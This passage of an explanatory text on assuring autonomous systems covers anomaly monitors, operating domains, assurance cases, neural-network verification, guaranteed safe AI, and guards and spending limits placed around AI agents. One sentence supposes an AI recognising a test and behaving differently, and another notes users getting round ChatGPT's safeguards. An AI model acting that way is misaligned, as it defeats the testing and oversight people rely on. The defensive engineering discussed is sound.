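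Pulling over is often a good fallback after a minor collision, since a car that stays in a traffic lane may be hit again, but it is dangerous if someone may be under the car. One of the taxi's sensors could detect part of her, and the taxi could have stayed where it was, which was safer. Instead, the software treated one explanation of the impact as certain. If it had still treated a person under the car as a possibility, it would have had to rule that out before moving. Cruise's recall covered 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after such a collision.

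### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Engineers cannot write a separate monitor for an event nobody has thought of, but they can train a program to recognise ordinary sensor data and raise an alarm when new data look different. This is called anomaly detection, or novelty detection when the aim is to find new kinds of situation.

Aslam and colleagues tested such a monitor with a person lying in the path of their car. The training data included pedestrians, but none lying down. The monitor flagged the scene as an anomaly, and the car made an emergency stop and recorded the data. After the researchers retrained the recognition software with this recording, it recognised the person as a pedestrian and the monitor raised no alarm.

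The researchers describe this car park demonstration as qualitative, so it gives no estimate of how often the monitor would miss something. In the first test, the anomaly monitor stopped the car to protect the pedestrian, but after retraining, the ordinary driving software had to respond correctly to the person it had recognised.

The full design could respond to an anomaly by switching to a simpler recognition program instead of stopping. This program groups laser readings and matches the groups to shapes, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The researchers had not yet tested the automatic switch. They would also need to test the simpler program on unusual scenes, because someone lying in the road may not match the expected cylinder.

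Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, reports that deep learning and large pre-trained vision models have greatly improved anomaly detection in images. He considers the methods mature but states that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. One reason is that a new situation may produce the same sensor readings as a familiar one, as in the glass door example.

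A detector's miss rate on new situations is also difficult to measure. By the rule of three, 300 unfamiliar scenes without a miss would support a claim that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 100. But engineers have to find or invent those scenes, and the situations they have not thought of may be quite different.

Frequent false alarms can make a detector useless. Suppose a detector examines 10 images a second during a five-minute trip and wrongly flags 1 familiar image in 1,000. It will examine 3,000 images and raise about 3 false alarms per trip. Engineers could require five flagged images in a row before the robot brakes, but at 2 metres per second the robot would travel another metre in that time. They could also make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the events it is meant to detect.

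Dietterich also recommends watching for near misses, since these can reveal a new kind of failure before anyone is hurt. A simple monitor can record some of them, such as extreme braking or coming too close to an object, but not all. For example, if a pedestrian jumps out of the way of a car, the car may stay the required 2 metres from that person throughout, and its records will show nothing wrong. To recognise this as a near miss, software has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not jumped. Dietterich says that AI still needs methods for this.

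### How much a monitor can reduce the risk

Even with these limits, monitoring can turn some silent failures into detected ones. Suppose an assumption behind the robot's proof is false on 1 trip in 1,000. Without a monitor, engineers who want a cautious estimate have to count all of these trips as possible collisions. Now suppose a monitor warns in time on 90 per cent of them, and the fallback then works 95 per cent of the time. In a million trips:

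- the assumption is false on 1,000;
- the monitor misses 100 of these or warns too late;
- the fallback fails on 45 of the other 900.

That leaves 145 possible collisions instead of 1,000, so the monitor has reduced this part of the risk to about a seventh. The engineers have to measure both percentages, and the 95 per cent may be far too high if the fallback relies on the assumption that has just failed. They must also count any harm from false alarms, such as when a robot stops in front of a fire exit.

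Monitors can also help engineers correct their assumptions. If the robot records its braking rate every time it stops, engineers may find after a few weeks that grip is poor outside the kitchen every evening. The hospital can then keep the robot out of that corridor until the floor is dry.

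## Restricting the environment and arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

A hospital that keeps its delivery robot out of a wet corridor restricts the robot's environment without changing its program. The proof's assumption about braking then holds wherever the robot drives. Making an assumption true is often cheaper than building a machine that doesn't need it. Some risk remains, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable.

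### Fences and other restrictions

Suppose a factory puts a robot arm inside a fence. Opening the gate cuts power to the arm's motors, and the arm stops 0.5 seconds later. Someone who runs in at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time. If the gate is more than 2.5 metres from anything the arm can touch, which leaves a metre for an outstretched hand, nobody who enters through it can reach a moving arm. The engineers don't need a sensor that recognises people, but they do have to assume that the gate switch works, nobody climbs the fence and nobody is still inside when the gate closes.

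A delivery robot on a public pavement shares it with toddlers, dogs, wheelchair users and, occasionally, someone who tries to damage it. Engineers can limit the robot's weight and speed and choose its streets, but they cannot keep people away. Its safety therefore depends on detecting people and allowing for what they might do. A robot fenced off from people can stop without harming anyone, but one that stops on a narrow pavement may force a wheelchair user into the road.

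*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar of safety specialists. It notes that factories could reduce the risk from AI-based parts with safety functions that don't use AI, but that these would be hard to adapt to a more open environment. A gate switch, for example, protects people only if they all come in through the gate.

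Each restriction has a cost, and somebody has to enforce it:

| Restriction | What it makes true | Cost | Who must enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fence with a gate switch | Nobody is near the machine while it moves | Floor space, and a halt at every entry | The factory, which must stop staff from disabling the switch |
| Geofence, a boundary on the robot's map | The robot uses only streets that engineers have studied | No deliveries elsewhere | The robot's software, and the staff who update the map |
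| Limits on speed and force | Collisions are gentle | Slower work and lighter loads | The manufacturer, and the staff who load the machine |
| Fixed partners | The machine works only with equipment that engineers have checked | A new analysis for each new device | Whoever buys and connects equipment |
| Controlled access | Everyone nearby knows how the machine moves | Training, and no casual visitors | Site managers |

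*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a June 2024 workshop, finds the clearest successes in constrained settings such as closed factories and warehouses. It describes these constraints as often sensible, but warns that engineers still cannot make equally strong claims about open environments. This finding comes from experts' discussion of 11 case studies, not from a comparison of accident rates. Waymo's record on public streets suggests that good results are possible with fewer restrictions, though its cars also operate only in chosen areas.

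Restrictions can also defeat a machine's purpose. The workshop report mentions systems that are safe only because they are no longer meaningfully autonomous.

### Operating domains

An operating domain is the set of conditions under which a system may run. The car industry calls it the operational design domain. The ISO 34501 definition, quoted in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), includes limits on place, time of day, environmental conditions, and the kinds of road and traffic. For the pavement robot, the domain might be the paved footpaths of one district, between 7 a.m. and dusk, when there is no snow.

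No such list mentions everything. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two ways to treat omissions, both available in the OpenODD format. Anything the list omits is outside the domain under a restrictive definition and inside it under a permissive one. For example, if nobody thought about street markets, the robot would be allowed to operate in them only under a permissive definition.

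The restrictive reading is safer, but it works only if someone or something recognises the market. Taken literally, it would also ban the robot from any street with a loose balloon. Vague limits such as "light rain" are also a problem, because people can disagree about whether the rain has exceeded them. A limit of 2 millimetres an hour can be checked with a rain gauge.

The agricultural framework also describes a standard that requires manufacturers to define the domain and makes operators responsible for keeping the system inside it. So if a café owner sends the robot out in snow, it can still slide into someone even if the manufacturer has met the standard.

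Even a narrow domain contains more situations than anyone can list, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges for driving. A system can also be forced out of its domain, for example when fog comes down while the robot is halfway across a road. A monitor might detect the fog, but the robot still needs something safe to do next. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a vehicle should have an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly pushes it out of its domain. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, the industry still lacks a common view of how much risk is acceptable at that moment.

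### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 is an international standard for road vehicles. It covers harm that a vehicle can cause when none of its parts has broken, because its requirements were incomplete or its technology has limits, such as a camera that cannot see a pedestrian against low sun.

As *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains, the standard divides scenarios according to whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The same division for the pavement robot might look like this:

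| | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Dry pavement in daylight | Wet leaves on a slope, where the robot may slide |
| Unknown | A street performer in costume, whom the robot passes safely | A polished lorry that reflects the pavement, so that the scanner reports a clear path |

Engineers could fill in the bottom row only after the event. They try to make the unknown unsafe group as small as possible by studying what might trigger dangerous behaviour, running simulations and testing on real streets. If they discover the problem with the lorry this way, it becomes a known unsafe scenario. They can then add a different sensor or keep the robot away from loading bays.

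According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (2024), the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. After release, developers must keep monitoring vehicles in use. One purpose of this monitoring, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), is to check whether the estimate of risk at release was accurate.

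Nobody can measure the size of the unknown unsafe group directly, because counting its scenarios would mean listing them, which would make them known. The count would also depend on how finely engineers sorted the scenarios, as with the hospital's trip records.

Even a correct count of unknown unsafe scenarios would not give the risk. Suppose the robot has 1,000 such scenarios that each occur once in a billion trips, and one more that occurs once in 1,000. Fixing 900 of the rare ones would reduce the chance of meeting an unsafe scenario by less than 0.1 per cent, while fixing the common one would reduce it by 99.9 per cent. Engineers can estimate how often the robot meets such scenarios, as long as their test trips resemble later use.

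The standard leaves important judgements to its readers. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the standard often uses the term "hazardous behaviour" without defining it, so two companies may count different events. Troubitsyna and colleagues add that it gives no guidance on how safe is safe enough.

Narrowing the operating domain can remove unknown scenarios without anyone having to discover them. If a delivery robot stops work at dusk, it avoids the hazards of working in the dark, including those nobody has thought of. The rule may add a few hazards, such as the robot being stranded on a dark pavement because its last delivery took too long.

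### When a system's partners change

A warehouse that buys a new forklift changes the environment of every robot already there. *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015) explains that safety standards call for engineers to consider every operating mode of every system that will work together. They can't do this for a system that nobody has designed yet.

In Rushby's account of integration, components stay safe together if none of them relies on assumptions about the others, but there may be few such components. A robot that always leaves room to walk past may seem to need no assumptions about other robots, but two of them can block a corridor if they stop side by side.

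Most components can guarantee safety only under certain assumptions, and Trapp proposes giving them conditional safety certificates. Each certificate states what a system guarantees and what it requires of other systems. For example, a warehouse robot might guarantee that it will be standing still in any collision, provided that other vehicles stay below 1.5 metres per second. A forklift can guarantee that it stays below this speed in its slow mode. When the two meet, their software compares certificates and the forklift slows down.

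The software chooses only between options that engineers prepared in advance, so certificates cover what Trapp calls "known unknowns". A more flexible system might revise its own safety argument during use, but Trapp expects authorities to be less willing to accept it.

Two components may also affect each other in ways that neither component's certificate covers. In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby (2011) distinguishes interactions along unintended routes from unexpected behaviour along intended ones. Aircraft designers deal with unintended routes by partitioning, which stops programs on a shared computer from overwriting each other's memory or taking all the processor's time.

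For intended routes, a search tool can help find missing assumptions. Rushby applied one to a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors do the same calculation and shut down if their answers differ. The tool looked for ways the pair could still give a wrong answer, and Rushby ended up with four assumptions. One excluded the case where both processors work perfectly but receive different wrong inputs that happen to produce the same answer. Designers can prevent this by making the processors compare their inputs as well.

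Rushby later suggested a similar search for hazards that arise only when devices are combined, like the fire risk from a surgical laser and an anaesthesia machine. The laser's model would record that it is a source of energy, and the anaesthesia machine's model would record a large flow of oxygen. A shared model of the environment would include the rule that energy and oxygen together can cause a fire. A program could then find the hazard before anyone switched the devices on, and people could add each newly discovered hazard to the shared model.

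Rushby called this idea speculative and knew of nobody who had tried it. The search would also miss any hazard that the models leave out, such as one system overloading another's computer until it overheats.

### An assurance case for a warehouse

In this example, twenty robots carry shelves of goods around a fenced area in a warehouse. Workers outside the fence take goods from the shelves through openings, and technicians sometimes go in to pick up fallen boxes. The owners want to know whether they can safely open the warehouse.

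The engineers start with a claim, that the chance of a robot seriously injuring anyone is less than 1 in 10,000 per year. They argue that a robot could do this only by hitting someone inside the fence, breaking out or dropping its load on a worker at an opening. For each possibility they make a narrower claim, and then look for evidence and doubts:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
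| Robots stay still while anyone is inside | A proof about the program that cuts the power; 3,000 test openings of the gates | Someone may still be inside when the gate closes | Everyone entering takes a key, and the robots cannot restart until all the keys are back |
| Robots stay inside the fence | Collision tests at full speed and full load | The tests used new fencing | Inspect the fence every month |
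| No load falls on a worker | Tipping tests with full shelves | Staff may overload the top shelf | Weigh each shelf before a robot lifts it |
| Robots cannot injure anyone in any other way | A hazard analysis by experienced engineers | A battery fire could fill the building with smoke | Add a claim about fire, with its own evidence |

The argument needs the claim that robots cannot injure anyone in any other way, because the other three claims could all be true and the warehouse could still be dangerous. The formal proof supports only part of one row.

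*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) states that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby trace such accidents to the requirements themselves, or to the hazard analysis and assumptions behind them. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after flight-control software pushed its nose down. They write that its developers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor.

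### Defeaters and indefeasibility

Bloomfield and Rushby developed a stricter method for writing assurance cases, called Assurance 2.0. It builds arguments from five kinds of step:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise, for instance by turning "the robots are safe" into a maximum chance of injury per year.
- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts, as the table does.
- **Substitution** replaces one claim with another, such as "the gate switch worked in 3,000 tests" with "the gate switch works".
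- **Calculation** derives one value from others, such as a stopping distance from speed and braking rate.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to a test record, proof or measurement.

They generally expect each step to be deductive, so that if the narrower claims are true, the broader one must be true too. The step from 3,000 tests to "the gate switch works" therefore needs a theory of why those tests represent later use.

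A defeater is a doubt about part of the case, stated as a claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which contradict a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which challenge the reason for believing it. "A technician was inside while the robots were moving" rebuts the claim that the robots stay still. "The tests used new fencing" undercuts the reason for believing that the robots stay inside, though the fence may still be strong enough. Before a case is complete, its writers must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk. They keep the refuted ones on record because a reviewer may have the same doubt.

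The whole argument must also be indefeasible, meaning that its writers cannot think of any new information that would change their conclusion. Rushby (2020) explains in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that knowing a system is safe would require omniscience, so people must settle for well-justified belief. The test is demanding, but it depends on what people can imagine, so the hospital's engineers might have passed it in good faith before anyone mentioned the mop.

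Some doubts survive the search. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reviews Bloomfield and Rushby's categories of residual doubt and adds contextual doubt, which concerns outside conditions that the developer doesn't control. At the warehouse, the categories might apply like this:

| Doubt about | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The logic of the argument | The claims in the table may not cover every kind of injury |
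| The evidence | A gate switch may behave differently after a year of dust |
| Valid reasoning that is wrong for this setting | "A stopped robot is harmless" is false if it stops in front of a fire exit |
| Outside conditions | The warehouse may start to store flammable goods |

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses probability as an additional tool for weighing doubts. Suppose the engineers are 99 per cent confident in each of the four claims in the warehouse case. The doubts add up to at most 4 per cent, so the engineers can be at least 96 per cent confident that all four claims are true, even if the doubts have a common cause. With 50 such claims, that minimum falls to 50 per cent. A long case can therefore provide little overall confidence even if each part looks convincing.

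### The objection from confirmation bias

People who have to argue that a system is safe may notice mainly what supports their conclusion. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. All 14 people on board died. An official review found that many of those involved in the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway.

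Bloomfield and Rushby agree about the danger and call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance. They therefore make the search for objections part of the method. Engineers can also try to refute the opposite claim, that the robots will injure someone, or ask other people to write a case against the system.

They also ask how much each piece of evidence adds, and whether it would support the opposite claim too. Suppose the warehouse has run for a year without an injury. The chance of that is about 99 per cent if it averages one injury in 100 years, and still about 90 per cent if it averages one in 10 years, so the injury-free year hardly helps to tell a safe warehouse from a dangerous one.

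Now suppose a robot detects a dummy in all 20 tests. A sensor that misses 1 person in 1,000 would do this 98 per cent of the time, but one that misses 1 in 5 would do it only about 1 per cent of the time. The dummy tests are therefore much stronger evidence about the sensor.

These rules help people who are willing to find problems, but a company in a hurry can still write weak objections and dismiss them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and of numbers that create an illusion of rigour. It recommends recording why each objection was dismissed so that reviewers can check the reasoning. Reviewers are more likely to check it well if they don't depend on the warehouse opening on time.

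### Maintaining safety after deployment

The assurance case describes the warehouse on the day it opens. A year later, staff may have taped down a gate switch because they were missing their targets when they stopped the robots for every fallen box. The proof about the program that cuts the power is still valid, but the program no longer receives a signal when someone opens that gate.

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, holds that an organisation has to maintain a system's safety for as long as the system is in use. According to Rushby, analysts using STPA, her method of hazard analysis, model the system and its environment, including its developers and regulators, as a series of control systems. They then consider the effects of errors and disturbances in each.

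At the warehouse, a manager orders inspections, an inspector tests the gates and reports the results, and the manager closes any area with a faulty gate. This arrangement fails if the inspector has no time to test the gates, if nobody reads the reports, or if the manager loses a bonus whenever the robots stop.

The proof shows only what follows if the gate switches work. On Leveson's position, the organisation must also keep them working and find out when they don't. It can do so by giving each assumption in the safety case an owner, a regular check and a rule about what to do if the check fails. Troubitsyna and colleagues also want developers to update safety cases with data from use, and suggest monitoring violations of assumptions as well as accidents.

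Such checks can reveal danger before anyone gets hurt. Suppose inspectors make 200 surprise visits to the gates and find a disabled switch on 3 visits. If technicians go in ten times a day and the visits were typical, they enter about 55 times a year while the robots still have power. The managers then have to close the affected areas and find out why staff tape down the switches, even if this delays orders.

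## Learned components and AI agents

The warehouse's engineers could prove that a program cuts the power whenever someone opens a gate, because a gate switch is either open or closed. If the owners take down the fence, the robots have to recognise people with cameras. Engineers usually use a neural network for this, a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers called parameters. During training, software adjusts the parameters until the network labels most of a large set of example images correctly. The engineers hope that it will also label similar new images correctly.

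The delivery robot's braking program had an exact specification, which was to brake if the nearest obstacle is 2 metres away or less. A similar specification for a camera network would be to report a pedestrian whenever the image shows one. No program can check whether the network meets this specification without a mathematical rule that separates images of pedestrians from all other images. Nobody has such a rule, which is why engineers train a network instead. A specification that forbids a chatbot from giving harmful answers has the same problem, and people also disagree about what counts as harmful.

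### What verifiers prove about a neural network

Researchers cannot define "pedestrian", so they prove narrower properties. A common one is local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given image do not change the network's classification.

Let *x* be an image, written as a list of pixel values *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. For each possible label *k*, the network calculates a score *f*ₖ(*x*), and it chooses the label with the highest score. Suppose it gives *x* the label *c*. The network is locally robust at *x*, for changes of up to ε, if

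*f*꜀(*x*′) > *f*ₖ(*x*′) for every other label *k* and every image *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for all *i*

This means that *c* still gets the highest score if someone brightens or darkens any combination of pixel values by up to ε each. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² such images, a number with 1,466 digits, which is far too many to test.

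Verifiers instead calculate limits on each neuron's output, and split the problem when those limits are too loose. Imagine a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1, in which the correct label leads by

1.5 − max(*x*, 0) − max(−*x*, 0)

Taken separately, each "max" term lies between 0 and 1, so the lead might be as low as −0.5, and the verifier cannot yet rule out a wrong answer. It then treats positive and negative values of *x* as two cases. In each case one of the terms is always 0, so the lead is at least 0.5, which proves the property. With 50 such neurons, the verifier might have to check up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion.

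*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest annual contest between such tools, in which thirteen took part. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (about 94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182.

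The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, but it appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed changes to just one pixel. The contest also included two vision transformers, which have a more complicated structure. Their designers gave them only two or three layers because larger ones are very difficult to verify.

Networks may also become less accurate when engineers train them to be provably robust. Ladner and colleagues give figures for several networks trained in this way, including two with the same design that sort small photographs into ten categories:

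| Largest change to each pixel value | Photographs labelled correctly | Labelled correctly, with proof of robustness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 84 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 8/255 | 57 per cent | 35 per cent |

A change of 8/255 is about 3 per cent of the range from black to white. A car that recognised only 57 per cent of pedestrians would be useless, even if it recognised them robustly.

Verifiers are part of the trusted base, like the proof checkers discussed earlier. In a competition between verifiers, the organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner and 94 for the tool in fourth place. They hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

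### What a robustness proof leaves out

A network can be locally robust even if its original answer is wrong. For example, a network that labels every possible image "empty corridor" is perfectly robust. The proof also does not cover most of the changes that occur in camera images during use. If the image shifts by one pixel, values along the edge of a white door may jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1, far more than 8/255.

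Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, object that engineers want accurate perception, not robustness. They discuss an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona on 18 March 2018. She was walking with a bicycle, and the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and later as a bicycle, and because the classification kept changing, it never correctly predicted her path. A proof that the classification is robust to tiny changes in any single sensor reading would not have ruled out these switches, because the readings changed as she and the car moved.

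Engineers can prove more useful properties when a network's inputs are physical quantities such as speed and distance. One set of problems in the 2026 contest covered nine control tasks, each with two to six such quantities. The tools had to prove, for every state within fixed limits, that a system starting in a safe region stays there. This is an invariant, like the one for the delivery robot.

Another set concerned the stability of a small drone. A second neural network, trained to imitate the drone's physics, predicts how the drone moves. A proof shows that the controller keeps the imitation stable, but someone still has to measure how closely the imitation matches a real drone.

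### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove much broader claims about AI, including claims about its effects on people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that every AI system whose failure could be dangerous should come with a guarantee built from three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
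- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that proves that the AI satisfies the safety specification in the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not.

The world model is E in the turnstile notation. The safety specification is closer to the requirement R than to S, because it describes effects in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs.

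Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful AI. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had a better theory. The theory was useful even though engineers have no complete model of a river or a storm.

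World models vary in how trustworthy they are. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is among the least trustworthy. Models of cause and effect that experts have checked in full are more trustworthy, as are models proved consistent with the laws of physics. A single system may combine several kinds, such as a precise model of its sensors and a much rougher one of people.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must consider. The first proof about the delivery robot was similar, in that it covered people approaching at any speed up to 1.6 metres per second, but it did not cover the child running at 3 metres per second.

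Writing the safety specification can be just as hard. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a detailed model of what happens after someone follows the advice. They could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model:

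1. **The model can include its own uncertainty.** If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
2. **Dangerous AI would need good models too.** An AI that can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible.
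3. **Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world.** A world model at least makes them explicit.

The first answer works only if engineers can find ε. They would have to estimate it from experience, which may be a poor guide to new situations. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps, but only about 0.005 per cent for 100,000.

The second answer seems weaker, because an AI can do harm with a model that is accurate about one plan, while a guarantee needs a model that covers every way the system might cause harm. The third is correct and is a good reason to write world models, but it shows only that other approaches have the same problem.

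### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put these ideas into practice in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. The plan had three parts:

- a language and software for writing world models and checking proofs;
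- machine learning to help experts build those models and to train AI systems that can be verified;
- applications in the real world.

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to work on applications. One team wanted to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

By autumn 2026, ARIA had moved away from the machine-learning part, for which it had planned an £18 million award. It is now putting more effort into the mathematical tools and applying them to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the rapid advance of AI and reports that Dalrymple has become technical adviser. ARIA says its core mission is still to build mathematical tools for assurance, and that early applications may also include microelectronics.

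The change is therefore not evidence that ARIA tried and failed to build large world models. But cybersecurity is an easier place to start, because a program's environment is largely other software, which engineers can describe much more precisely than a patient or a power grid's customers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports research on models derived from physical laws but notes that these "remain challenging to construct".

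### Can anyone prove that AI is safe?

Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach, at least in the near term. For example, engineers checked the landing software of NASA's Perseverance rover with formal methods, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely on Mars. Dickson also considers machines that make DNA to order, where proving that a new virus is harmless might require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers could simulate only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

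Omohundro, who wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and others, replies that engineers can design systems to make proof possible, and that AI makes proofs easy to produce. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could check each order against a list of banned sequences, and engineers could prove that the machine never makes a banned sequence without having to simulate a human body. But the proof would not show that the list contains every dangerous sequence.

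Dietterich argues that no one can prove a system safe in an open world. The system would have to quantify its uncertainty exactly in situations unlike any it has encountered, which he considers impossible. He supports proofs of narrower claims, but suggests calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that people can prove if certain assumptions hold. Researchers could then measure progress by how far they reduce those assumptions.

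Some of these disagreements are about the cost of proof, and others are about whether the world model is true:

| Question | What it concerns | What would help to answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can engineers prove facts about large programs? | Cost | Better tools, and simpler programs |
| Can a computer simulate a human body? | Cost and truth | Faster computers, but also measurements of real bodies |
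| Does the machine match the design in the proof? | Truth | Physical inspection |
| Does the list of banned sequences include every dangerous one? | Truth | Biological research |
| Has the model left out a way to cause harm? | Truth | Hazard analysis, and experience in use |

Recent evidence supports Omohundro on how much work verification takes. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, describes a four-week project in which AI agents helped to prove security properties of Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages. On older versions with known flaws, the agents correctly found that the proof could not succeed. The project covered only parts of the protocol, built on earlier verification work and still needed people at key stages. With Claude Code, Anthropic's AI tool for programmers, a team at Stony Brook University took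 two months to create the tool that came second in the neural-network contest. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, only 56 fewer than the winner.

Making proofs easier to produce does not show whether their assumptions about the world are true. AI may help with that too, by drafting world models, suggesting hazards or analysing measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using language models to write human-readable world models. But someone must still compare each model with the world. For questions such as which unknown viruses are dangerous, Dickson and Dietterich have the stronger case.

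### Guards around the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer not to rely on the AI where they can avoid it. They put simpler programs, called guards, around it. Like the decision module in the Simplex architecture, a guard can override the AI, and engineers can verify the guard by ordinary methods.

This works well for an unmanned aircraft that is safe while it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect that the aircraft is about to leave, and conventional controls can turn it back. The guard needs an accurate position but does not have to recognise anything. Designers can sometimes change a project to make such a guard possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own track does not need to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists.

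A self-driving car on a public street is much harder to guard. A simple program can check that the car's next move will not hit anything in its world model (its record of the road and everyone on it). But if an AI builds that model from camera images and misses a pedestrian, the program will miss the pedestrian too.

Suppose the delivery robot gets into 1,000 dangerous situations a year. In 800, the AI detects the obstacle but chooses a bad route, and in the other 200 it does not detect the obstacle. A guard that uses the same world model can prevent at most 800 collisions, even if engineers have proved its code correct.

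Engineers can give a guard its own simple sensors, such as a radar that triggers the brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this covers enough hazards. They cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, and forward collisions account for only some of these categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing emergency braking systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against cars crossing at junctions. A guard with simple sensors may also brake sharply for a cardboard box. A guard that uses AI could respond earlier and more gently, but engineers cannot verify it in the same way.

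Bloomfield and Rushby therefore compare several arrangements, including these:

| Arrangement | What happens if the AI misses a pedestrian | How far engineers can rely on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | Nothing else can respond | They have no strong assurance |
| A guard that uses the AI's world model | The guard misses the pedestrian too | They have no strong assurance |
| The same guard, with two different perception programs building the world model | The other program may detect the pedestrian | They have weak assurance |
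| A simple backup guard with its own sensors | The backup may brake, perhaps late and sharply | They can assure it for the hazards it covers |
| Two perception programs, a guard and a simple backup | The other program may detect the pedestrian, and the backup can still brake | They can assure the backup, which has to act less often |

The last arrangement resembles a nuclear power station, where one system controls normal operation, another keeps the plant within limits, and a third shuts it down in an emergency. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several simple backups for different conditions, such as one for heavy traffic and one for motorways. The car would then need a reliable way to tell which conditions it is in.

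Guards for language models depend on perception too. A program that blocks harmful advice has to recognise it, which usually takes another language model. An AI is easier to guard when fixed rules can check its output. If an AI writes a nurses' rota, a short program can check that nobody works two shifts in a row, regardless of how the AI produced the rota.

### Software agents with tools

An AI agent acts through tools, for instance by opening files, sending emails or making payments. These actions go through ordinary software, so engineers can put exact limits on them.

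Suppose the hospital uses an agent to order supplies and does not want it to spend more than £500 a day. If the day's payments so far are *p*₁, *p*₂, … , *p*ₖ, then after every payment

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ ≤ 500

The agent can pay only through a payment program, which keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would take the total above £500. Engineers can prove the invariant that the total never exceeds £500 without knowing anything about the AI, because the proof treats the AI as part of the program's environment and allows it to request any payments in any order.

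Even this short program can let the agent overspend. Suppose the agent has spent £400 and makes two requests for £80 at the same moment. If the program checks both requests before it records either, each check gives a total of £480, and the agent ends up spending £560. A model checker can find this kind of mistake. To prevent it, the program has to check and record each payment in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

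Engineers can set similar limits for other tools, but each one leaves some consequences open:

| Tool | A limit that engineers can state exactly | What the limit leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
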